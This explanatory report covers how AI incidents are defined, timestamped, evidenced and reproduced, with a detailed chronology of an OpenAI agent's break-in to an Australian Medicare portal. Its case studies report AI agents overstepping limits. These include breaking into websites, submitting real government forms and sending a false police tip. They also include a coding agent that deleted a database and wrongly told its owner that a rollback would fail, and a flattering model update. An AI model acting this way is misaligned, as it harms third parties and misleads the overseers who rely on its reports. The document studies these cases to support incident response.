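# Timestamps, provenance and coordination in real-time reporting of AI incidents

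## What an AI incident report is and who uses it

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or overstepped a limit, or in which a person used an AI system to do so. Developers, testers, security researchers, journalists and ordinary users write them. Some are many pages long and include logs, while others are a single social media post. Early reports are usually incomplete because their writers do not yet know what happened.

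Suppose a user posts a report this morning that a company's AI agent has emailed confidential customer files to strangers, and attaches a screenshot. An engineer at the firm that built the model has to decide whether to pull colleagues off other work. A business that runs the same agent has to decide whether to disrupt its work by switching the agent off, based on a claim from someone it doesn't know. A reporter's editor wants to know whether the claim is true. The customers, if they exist, don't know about it yet. The engineer, the business and the editor have only the post and screenshot to go on, and the agent may still be sending files while they wait for certainty.

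How well these people choose depends a good deal on which moments the report's dates record, where its evidence comes from, and which channel it reached them through. But first they need to know what kind of event they are dealing with.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

In 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that the US developer Anthropic was testing, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. This was an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, crossed a limit its operator had set, or both. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged the real-world impact of this and similar cases to be minimal, but the model had still submitted a sensitive form that it should not have.

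If a tester had noticed the half-completed form and stopped the run in time, the episode would have been a *near miss*, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

A *flaw* is a repeatable weakness in an AI system that could lead to an incident, whether or not it is a security weakness. An example is a medical chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms whenever the question is in Portuguese. A *software vulnerability* is narrower. It is a weakness in code or configuration that an attacker can use to breach a system's security, such as a login page that still accepts an old password after the user has changed it. The chatbot can hurt somebody without an attacker, so a security team that handles only attacks could easily turn away a report about it. Terms also differ between professions, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability".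 *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common AI reporting form, gives both words the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

The last and newest term is *control incident*, an incident in which an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a web browser) breaks its operator's limits without being told to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's testing. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public site and submitted that instead. It did this in May and again in August, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in total. The department processed none of them, but the case was still an incident rather than a near miss because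 the agent had already left the environment its operator had assigned to it.

Other bodies use the word "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves it for events that led to certain listed harms, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to one a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry there does not establish that the event happened as claimed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that news-based collection also picks up articles that are not about a single event, such as stories about a pattern or a potential vulnerability.

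Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split in law, where the EU counts only harm that has happened and California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. They also ask when a recurring failure is one incident and when it is many. A database could record the visa forms as one incident or as twenty. Totals from two databases are therefore hard to compare until someone has checked what each one counts.

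### When the AI system is the source

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) draws a firmer distinction between control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, and cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. This voluntary guidance from the US national standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency covers the training and evaluation of advanced agents, which the current administration calls "super intelligence".

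The two can happen together, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction. One can also happen without the other, and the agencies list agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or spend money without authority. The police tip belongs in this group because nobody's computer was insecure and the website accepted a form as it would from any visitor.

Some real incidents are hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. For the owners of those systems, these were cybersecurity incidents regardless of what the models had understood. Whether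 they were also control incidents is harder to say. The operator had told the models to attack something, but not these systems, so the answer depends on what the instructions covered and whether the models had reason to realise that their targets were real.

A control incident must also be uninstructed, which the agencies define as meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act. This excludes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The agent's behaviour may look just as alarming from outside, but the AI system was attacked first and then acted on the attacker's instructions.

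The agencies do not mention *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that a user writes to get a model to break its own rules. Hoefer extends the reasoning to jailbreaks, and this is sound because a person is directing the model in those cases too. A jailbreak can also count as a cybersecurity incident under the US legal definition the agencies quote, which includes violations of acceptable use policies.

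In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed two groups of incidents: those in which the AI is the object of an attack, such as prompt injection, and those in which it is the subject. The second group included both malfunctions and deliberate misuse, so it put a criminal who got help from a model together with an agent that strayed from its task. The October definition separates them. This suits responders, who need to block a malicious user's account but stop a straying agent and check what contained it. Responders often cannot tell from the first report which kind of incident occurred, because a screenshot of what a model did seldom shows everything the model had read beforehand.

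### Who reads a report, and what for

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, was examining the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI found the problem and published a report on it, and the people affected belonged to neither AISI nor Anthropic.

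| Party | Role | What it needs from a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finder | Notices the event or flaw, and usually writes the first account | A form short enough to finish, and a reply |
| Developer | Builds the model | The exact model and version, and enough detail to reproduce the behaviour |
| Deployer | Runs the model in a product or workplace | Whether its own set-up is exposed, and what it can switch off meanwhile |
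| Affected third party | Bears the consequences, often without having chosen to use the system | What happened to it, whether it has stopped, and whom to call |
| Coordinator | Passes reports between finders and the organisations affected, and helps them agree on timing | Who else may have the problem, and whether it is already public |
| Regulator | Enforces legal duties | Who was responsible, how bad the harm was, and when the company knew |
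| Press | Informs the public | A source it can check, and preferably a second one |
| Incident database | Keeps a public record for later study | Dates, systems and harms in a consistent form |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was finder, developer and operator, and the police depended on it to learn that a homicide tip from its model was false. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police publicly criticised the delay.

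Developers also can't count on finding every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were technical faults in constantly monitored services. Small harms spread across many users' lives are presumably even harder for monitors to catch.

The needs in the table conflict. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and found that finders wanted few questions while recipients wanted thorough answers. The forms in the 12 existing reporting systems they compared varied widely in length. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, and the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. A longer form did not necessarily include the right questions. Developers said that "Claude" alone was too vague, because the name covers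 several models, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, but only two of the forms included that question.

Incident databases hold only what somebody has published or volunteered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that this leaves out the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need to work out a cause. The developer may have all of these, but outsiders cannot study a report that stays inside the company.

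A single template may not suit everyone who uses incident reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. This list leaves open what a report is for. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether a report should explain an incident's cause or only flag that the incident deserves investigation, and flagging needs far less information. Candour also creates legal risk for the company. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed and when the company found out would help a plaintiff or prosecutor about as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

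### Credible and actionable

Any of these readers has two separate things to judge. A report is *credible* if there is good reason to believe it. It is *actionable* if it tells the receiver enough to do something useful. People tend to run the two together, because a detailed report feels more believable, but either quality can occur alone. Here is an invented report that arrives at an AI developer:

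A hospital's chief pharmacist sent this report from her work address, with the signed incident log: "Last month an AI tool gave one of our nurses the wrong dose for a child."

The developer has every reason to believe her and almost nothing to work with. Which tool was it? Did it run this developer's model at all? Now an invented message to an online shop:

> From a throwaway address: since 09:00 UTC today, version 4.2 of your refund agent has been paying every claim twice.

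The message includes no evidence for the claim, and a hoaxer could easily type a version number. But the shop can check its payment records and find out within minutes whether the claim is true. A report like this is worth attention because it is easy to check, and confirmation from the records would make it credible.

Whether a report can be acted on also depends on who receives it. The pharmacist's message would be far more useful to her hospital's IT department, which knows what software it bought. Anthropic left the affected organisations' names out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency directly, so the agencies could act. Other readers got less detail and had less to check the account against.

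The Philadelphia tip was itself a report, and it fails on both counts. The model gave no name or contact details, so a detective had nobody to call back. It wrote, as Stan quotes it, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," which gave the detective no time or street to look into.

### Three older practices

Other fields faced parts of this problem first. *Incident response* is how an organisation detects an attack on its computers, contains it and restores service. It took shape after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, when administrators needed to coordinate immediately but had no shared point of contact.

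The *CVE process* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software vulnerability a single identifier. The US non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999 because vendors and security tools were using different names for the same vulnerability, which made it hard to tell whether two warnings described the same problem.

An *outage postmortem* is an account that engineers write once a failed service is running again. It covers what broke, why, and what they will change. It is meant to prevent the same failure from happening twice, and many companies keep personal blame out of it so that the people involved will be frank.

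AI developers can borrow from all three, though the fit is imperfect. The October guidance explicitly builds on the first, including in how to collect and keep evidence. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) recommends cybersecurity's shared identifiers and first-hand, validated reports as models, but warns that AI failures depend closely on the setting in which a system runs, and that their causes are hard to infer from what an observer can see. With the visa applications, for example, the State Department said that its systems were never compromised, so it had no vulnerability to patch or give an identifier. Anthropic instead changed its own testing by turning off live internet access.

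## Which moment a timestamp records

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, in September. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, put the delay at a month, while Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) puts it at 84 days. Both figures are roughly right, because the first counts from when OpenAI discovered the break-in and the second from the break-in itself.

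Readers can't do much with a date in an incident report until they know which moment it records and whose clock it came from.

### Seven times and the gaps between them

| Time | What happens then |
| --- | --- |
| Occurrence | The event itself, with a start and an end |
| Detection | Somebody first notices it |
| Notification | Somebody sends word to the affected party |
| Receipt | A person at the affected party reads the message |
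| Confirmation | Someone checks the claim and finds that it is true |
| Publication | The public learns of it |
| Correction | Someone changes an account they gave earlier |

The end of an occurrence can be hard to determine. An agent's run may last ten minutes while a password it exposed stays exposed for weeks, and the system's owner will care about the longer period. Reporters should record who detected an event as well as when, because a developer and an affected organisation may notice it months apart, or one of them may never notice it. If an automatic alert fired on Monday and nobody opened it until Thursday, the report should give both days.

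"The delay" could mean any of the 21 intervals between two of the seven times, and different intervals point to different problems. A long gap between occurrence and detection suggests weak monitoring. A gap between detection and notification means somebody knew but had not yet told the people affected, and a gap between notification and receipt means the message sat unread. The receiver then has to check the claim, which can be slow if the receiver is short of staff or the message was vague. Publication may be delayed deliberately, for instance to let engineers repair a weakness before attackers hear of it. A legal deadline can start at any of several of these moments, depending on the law.

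Comparisons of reporting delays are misleading when they measure different intervals. Fischer and Presta compare OpenAI's month with the nearly two months that Google waited after its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. But OpenAI's month ended when it told the affected agency, while Google's figure covers the time until it told the public. In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed between detection and the public announcement, which is much closer to Google's figure.

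### Time zones and offsets

Suppose a log records that an agent sent an email at 09:30 on 10 September. That time comes 14 hours later in New York than in Sydney, so the entry is of little use until someone finds out which time zone it uses.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the reference from which countries set their clocks, and it has no daylight saving. A local time becomes unambiguous once the writer adds its *offset*, the number of hours and minutes by which local clocks are ahead of UTC or behind it. RFC 3339, an internet standard from 2002, lays down a way to write the two together. The date comes first, from year to day, followed by the letter T, the time and the offset. A final Z stands for an offset of zero. These two lines therefore record the same moment, although their dates differ:

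```
2026-06-19T04:30:00+10:00
2026-06-18T18:30:00Z
```

To get from the first line to the second, subtract the offset. Ten hours before 04:30 is 18:30 on the previous day.

Web page metadata often gives the same moment in two time zones. In The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026), a news story about Australia's speech to the UN, one field gives the last update as 23:52:17 on 24 September at +00:00, and another gives it as 09:52:17 on 25 September at +10:00. Someone who copied only the dates would think the page had changed on two different days.

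A missing or wrong offset is harder to deal with. The metadata of NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) give the publication time as 01:14:11 with a Z (for UTC), and also as 05:14:11 with no offset. New York is four hours behind UTC in September, and the page's time-zone setting is US Eastern. Software probably labelled a New York time as UTC, which would make the true UTC time 05:14. This is a guess, and an investigator would want a second record before relying on it.

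Time zone abbreviations are riskier than UTC offsets. Australians sometimes write "EST" for their own eastern time, and Americans will read it as US Eastern time. A place's offset can also change during an investigation, as Sydney's did on 4 October 2026, from ten hours to eleven. It is safest to record UTC, put the local time beside it for readers, and keep the timestamp's original text so others can check the conversion.

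### Clocks and logs

A correctly written time can still be wrong because the clock was wrong. The quartz crystal in an ordinary computer may run fast or slow by about 20 parts per million, which comes to 1.7 seconds a day and nearly a minute a month. Computers correct this *drift* by asking a time server, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer notes on its own clock when its request leaves (t1) and when the reply arrives (t4). The server notes on its clock when the request arrives (t2) and when the reply leaves (t3). The computer then works out:

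```
clock error = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2
round trip  = (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)
```

Suppose the request leaves at 0.000 seconds and the reply arrives at 0.110, while the server records 2.050 and 2.060. The clock error is (2.050 + 1.950) / 2 = 2 seconds, so the computer is 2 seconds behind the server. The round trip took 0.1 seconds. The first formula assumes that the request and the reply travelled equally fast. If they did not, the result can be wrong by at most half the round trip, or 0.05 seconds.

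Clock error matters when an investigator compares two machines' logs. If one clock could be wrong by up to three seconds and the other by up to two, the investigator can't tell from a four-second gap between their entries which event came first. The gap would have to be more than five seconds, and an agent can take many steps in that time.

Many logs also record two times for each entry. The *event time* is when the event happened, according to the clock on the machine where it happened. The *ingestion time* is when the central log store received the entry. The two are usually seconds apart, but a machine that loses its connection may store its entries and send them hours later. If an agent deletes a file at 23:50 UTC on Monday and the entry reaches the log store at 02:10 on Tuesday, an engineer who searches Monday's entries by ingestion time will not find the deletion, and may tell the file's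 owner that the agent did nothing that day.

A chronology should use event times where it can, but they depend on the local clock, and someone who controls the machine can alter them. The ingestion time comes from a separate machine and at least gives a latest possible moment for the event. A cryptographic timestamp similarly proves that a record existed by a certain time, but it can't correct an event time that was already wrong. A date in a model's own output is much weaker evidence, since a language model has no clock of its own and may be repeating a date from its prompt or guessing.

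The exact time is often unknown, in which case the report should give the earliest and latest possible times. "Around 4 to 5am" is such a range. A bare date is also a range, because 15 September in Canberra runs from 14:00 UTC on the 14th to 14:00 UTC on the 15th. "By 12 August" gives a latest time but no earliest. The length of an interval between two uncertain times is also a range. The shortest possible interval runs from the latest start to the earliest end, and the longest from the earliest start to the latest end.

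### The Medicare portal in two time zones

OpenAI had asked its agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent was running on an internal model without the full safeguards of the company's public products, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agent had trouble finding the figures, got into the Medicare statistics portal without permission, and retrieved internal files there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

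Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Its times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time (AEST, UTC+10).

| Event | Which time it is | AEST | UTC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
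| Agent enters the portal | Occurrence | 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | 18 June, about 18:00 to 19:00 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | Detection, at the latest | By the end of 12 August | By 14:00 on 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | Notification | 10 September, 02:42 | 9 September, 16:42 |
| Services Australia finds the email | Receipt | 11 September, 14:12 | 11 September, 04:12 |
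| Services Australia confirms the weakness | Confirmation | 15 September | 14:00 on 14 September to 14:00 on 15 September |
| Prime Minister announces the break-in | Publication | 24 September, morning | 14:00 on 23 September to 02:00 on 24 September |

The announcement also has two dates in the press. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke in New York, and his office's transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), is headed Thursday 24 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) dates the announcement to Wednesday. It was Wednesday in New York but already Thursday in Canberra, where Albanese said two ministers would hold their own press conference "soon this morning".

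With every time in UTC, the intervals are simple subtractions:

| From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | Detection | Up to 55 days |
| Detection | Notification | At least 28 days |
| Notification | Receipt | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| Receipt | Confirmation | 3.4 to 4.4 days |
| Confirmation | Publication | 8 to 9.5 days |
| Occurrence | Notification | 82 days and about 22 hours |
| Notification | Publication | About 14 days |
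| Occurrence | Publication | About 97 days |

The first two lengths are limits because "by 12 August" leaves open how much earlier OpenAI knew. The company itself says "mid-August". Its review began only after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so detection can't have come much earlier than 12 August.

The figure of 84 days, which does not appear in the table, comes from subtracting 18 June from 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) does this subtraction explicitly. Albanese had given both dates at his press conference, and Pearlman (2026) repeats them in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* without counting the days. But the subtraction mixes time zones, because 18 June is the date of the break-in in UTC and in the United States, while 10 September is the date of the email in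 Australia. Within either zone the difference is 83 calendar days, from 18 June to 9 September in UTC or from 19 June to 10 September in AEST. The exact elapsed time was an hour or two less than 83 days.

Another possible explanation is that the 84 days were counted from the start of the task rather than the moment the agent got in. Albanese said OpenAI's team used the model for research "on June 18", which could mean the task started that day. If that was 18 June in Australia, 84 days would be a fair count. But the chronology from the parliamentary documents lists nothing that early, and a mix of two time zones seems more likely.

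An error of one day in 84 wouldn't change anyone's opinion of OpenAI, but the same error matters more over short intervals. Someone who took the email's date from a UTC log and the date it was read from an Australian log would conclude that it waited two days, when it waited a day and a half.

### OpenAI's share of the delay and the government's

Of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, nearly 83 came before OpenAI sent its email. For up to 55 of those days, the company did not know what its agent had done. This part of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than candour, and OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff to review it urgently.

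The delay of four weeks or more after detection is harder to defend. OpenAI said in its blog post, cited by Smalley and Greig, that it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. But Services Australia had repairs under way by 14 September, four days after the email. It could probably have started them in August if OpenAI had written then, even with incomplete information.

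The government had its own delays. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, which the agency's cybersecurity team checked in a "daily sweep". An email to an inbox checked daily should not wait much more than 24 hours, but this one waited 35 and a half. Unless Thursday's sweep took place before the email arrived at 2.42 am, the team either missed the email or did not do the sweep that day.

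The team began to validate the claim on Monday, after the weekend. That day the agency's security chief warned other executives about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI's email had similarly called it a "security vulnerability", though it also described what the model had done. A manager who heard only those phrases would have known that the portal had a flaw, but not that an outsider had already used it. That may be one reason the news spread slowly.

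On 15 September Services Australia confirmed the weakness and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The minister heard at the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's 10 September email, which makes it Saturday 19 September. That fits Albanese's recollection that he and his office heard "on the weekend". Some reports could be read as counting the nine days from the confirmation, which would put the date at 24 September, the day of the announcement. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

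If the delay is counted from when OpenAI knew, OpenAI accounts for at least 28 days and the government for about 14, roughly two-thirds and one-third. The unread email, which drew much attention, accounts for a day and a half. The government spent part of its 14 days finding out what had happened, and Albanese gave this as the reason for not speaking sooner. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its 28 days.

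*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security, who thought the main lesson was how long OpenAI and the government each took to detect the break-in. According to the published chronology, Services Australia did not detect it until OpenAI wrote.

### The complaint and the apology

Albanese objected to the lateness of the notice and to the way OpenAI delivered it, "an email sent to just the public mailbox". He said he had raised this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The first public reply was defensive. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes a spokesperson who said that OpenAI had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. The statement was true but did not address when or how OpenAI had notified them.

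A few days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which is dated 28 September, though Smalley and Greig date the apology to Tuesday the 29th. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies up to date. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman reports him saying that the company had learnt to inform people early, "even with partial information". Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and regular updates, and said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

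At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police its notice about July's false murder tip on 7 October. It took about as long as OpenAI to go from occurrence to notification. Whether Anthropic met Orr's standard depends on when it detected the tip, because "within a matter of days" only makes sense if counted from detection.

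### One incident with several dates

OpenAI's agents had also been on the websites of three other Australian bodies in June, and OpenAI did not notify all four at the same time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. A report that OpenAI "notified Australia on 10 September" would therefore be correct for only two of the four. OpenAI's review had found all four cases in mid-August, so the last body waited about two weeks longer than the first.

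The account of the break-in changed too. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Its apology of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. For 18 days, the agency had a written assurance that turned out to be wrong and would affect which passwords it needed to change. A chronology that stops at notification omits this correction. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that the company disclosed a further case on 2 October, which made the list of four agencies out of date within a week.

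### Why order does not establish cause

Listing the times in a single column doesn't show that each event caused the next, though readers may assume it does. The order can rule out a cause, since an event on Tuesday can't have caused one on Monday.

OpenAI notified the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese went public. The publicity may have forced OpenAI to write, but Smalley and Greig report a different explanation from the company, that this case had fallen below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The dates fit both accounts. They don't establish whether the notice or the announcement came first, because Stanciuc gives the day of the notice but no hour or time zone. An internal message sent before the announcement, in which OpenAI staff decided to contact the institute, would be evidence that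 publicity was not the reason.

An agent's log raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. The failure looks like the reason for the switch, and Albanese said the agent was looking for ways around repeated blocks. To establish that, an investigator would look for a step in the log where the agent cites the failure in choosing what to do next. Developers can also rerun the task many times, with and without the block, to see whether the agent goes to the portal less often without it.

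Two events can also happen close together because of a third event. Coker notes that Albanese's announcement came a day after Altman called for global AI safeguards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. In New York time, both happened on the same day. When a journalist asked whether wider arguments over AI had influenced his timing, Albanese said the government had been establishing the facts. Both men were in New York that day because the UN was meeting there.

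## Evidence that a reported output or action is real

A screenshot of an agent emailing customer files to strangers is weak evidence on its own, because web browsers let visitors edit the text of any page on their own screen. A forger can open a real conversation, replace the model's answer and capture the result. The fonts and layout will look right because the rest of the page is real.

The engineer needs evidence with better *provenance* (a documented origin and history of handling), preferably evidence the sender could not have altered. The table lists six common forms, roughly from weakest to strongest.

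| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | Very little alone | Someone edited the page or image, or cropped out an earlier instruction | Nobody, from the image alone |
| Pasted transcript | Very little alone, but others can rerun the text | Someone rewrote it or left out messages | Nobody, from the text alone |
| Shared conversation link | The developer's service stored this conversation | It may omit the user's saved settings, and the user can delete it | Anyone with the link, while it works |
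| Archived page | A web page showed this content on a given date | The page itself may have contained a fake | Anyone, while the archive keeps the copy |
| API response with request identifier | What the model returned, if the developer's record matches | The user can edit the saved copy | The developer, while it keeps the record |
| Developer's server log | What the model received and returned | The developer can alter it or release only part | The developer, and anyone it lets in |

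A genuine screenshot can mislead as badly as a fake one. If a user asks a chatbot for a threatening letter to put in a thriller and posts only the letter, the model did write every word, but readers will mistake the letter for a real threat.

A shared link opens the conversation on the developer's own site, so a reader who checks the web address carefully has good reason to think the exchange took place. To guard against deletion, the finder can ask a public archive such as the Wayback Machine to save the page, which creates a dated copy that the finder can't edit. The copy's value as evidence depends on what the page contains, since an archived social media post with a fake screenshot proves only that somebody posted the screenshot.

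Programmers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which returns each answer as structured text, often with a unique request identifier. An outsider can't tell whether the finder changed the text afterwards, because these responses usually have no digital signature. But the developer can use the identifier to look up its own record of the response and compare it with the reported text.

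The developer's log is the best single record of what a model received and returned, but the developer has a stake in whether the report is confirmed. The log also covers only what passed through the developer's servers, so if a business downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer will have no log.

### Outputs and actions

A genuine screenshot of an agent's message "I have emailed the files" is evidence of an output, but it doesn't establish that the agent sent any email. Models sometimes report actions they never took, or get the results of real ones wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback would not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

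The best evidence of an action is usually in the system that the agent acted on. A developer's log can show that the model asked a tool to send an email, but the mail server's log shows whether the email went out. The recipient's copy is also useful because many mail systems add a signature called DKIM to outgoing messages. With the raw message, but not a photo of it, an investigator can check which domain signed it and whether the signed parts have changed. If the developer's log and the recipient's system agree, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

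Asking the model in a new chat whether it sent the files adds no evidence unless it has access to a record of the earlier run. Without that record, it can only produce a plausible answer.

### One screenshot, many articles

*Circular reporting* happens when several accounts seem to confirm one another but all come from the same original source. For example, a user posts a screenshot, a website writes about the post, a newspaper cites the website, and the user then cites the newspaper as proof. A chatbot that searches the web may summarise all of these, and its summary may look like another source.

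After Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in May 2024, people shared bad answers from the feature. Some were real, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The strangeness of the real answers made it easier to believe a fake screenshot in which the feature appeared to suggest that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times included the fake in its coverage and later issued a correction, as Reece Rogers reported in Wired's *Google Admits Its AI Overviews Search Feature Screwed Up* (2024).

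Wired examined another screenshot, which more than five million people had viewed on X. Its layout didn't match the way Google displayed AI Overviews, and Wired's staff couldn't get a similar answer. The layout was the better clue, because Google was removing bad answers by hand that week and a real one might also have been impossible to reproduce.

To judge how well supported a story is, a reader should count original sources rather than articles. It helps to look for a reporter who saw the log, reproduced the behaviour or got the developer to confirm it. A note that the company did not respond is not confirmation.

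### What others need to reproduce a result

Many flaws can be tested directly, provided that the finder records enough about the original test. Here is an invented example for the medical chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms in Portuguese:

```
Model:          medchat-3, snapshot of 2 October 2026
Tested:         10 November 2026, 14:05 to 14:40 UTC, through the API
System prompt:  attached in full
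Settings:       temperature 0.7, maximum answer length 800 tokens
Tools:          drug database lookup; its replies are attached
Conversation:   all three messages, in the original Portuguese;
                no saved memory or earlier chats
Attempts:       50
Result:         wrong unit in 6
```

The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses words, and *tokens* are the pieces of text that it reads and writes. A change to any of these could make the error more or less common. Translating the conversation into English could also do this, because it would remove the condition that triggers the flaw.

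Finders often leave out the number of attempts, and without it a single posted example doesn't show how often the error occurs. Six errors in 50 attempts is a rate of 12%, which would be alarming in a medical product. One error in 5,000 might still matter, but it calls for a different response.

Agents are harder to retest because their surroundings also change. NIST, NSA and CISA describe them as "nondeterministic", meaning that the same starting point can lead to different actions. If a tester reran the visa form task and the practice copy loaded this time, the result would be weak evidence about the original event. The finder should save the agent's instructions and the web pages, files and error messages it encountered.

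### Why a failed reproduction proves little

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all n runs is:

```
chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

for p = 0.02 and n = 20:   0.98^20 ≈ 0.67
```

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 67% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if a popular chatbot had a million relevant conversations a day, the same behaviour would occur about 20,000 times a day.

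A tester can also reverse the calculation to find an upper limit on the failure rate. After 20 attempts with no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%. For larger samples with no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit, so 1,000 attempts would put it near 0.3%.

A small test can miss even common behaviour. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). If that was the true rate and the runs were independent, someone who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of never seeing this behaviour.

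Attempts to reproduce an output aren't independent if the service returns a stored answer, so 20 identical replies may amount to one test. Replies can also differ when the temperature is set to zero. In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. They traced the differences to how servers group requests into batches, because the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic.

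The model may also have changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering, and three days later the company began withdrawing it. Someone who read a complaint in early May and tried the same prompt would have been testing a different version under the same name. Developers can also change a system prompt or safety filter without announcing it. Some offer fixed versions, or *snapshots*, through their APIs, but they eventually retire these.

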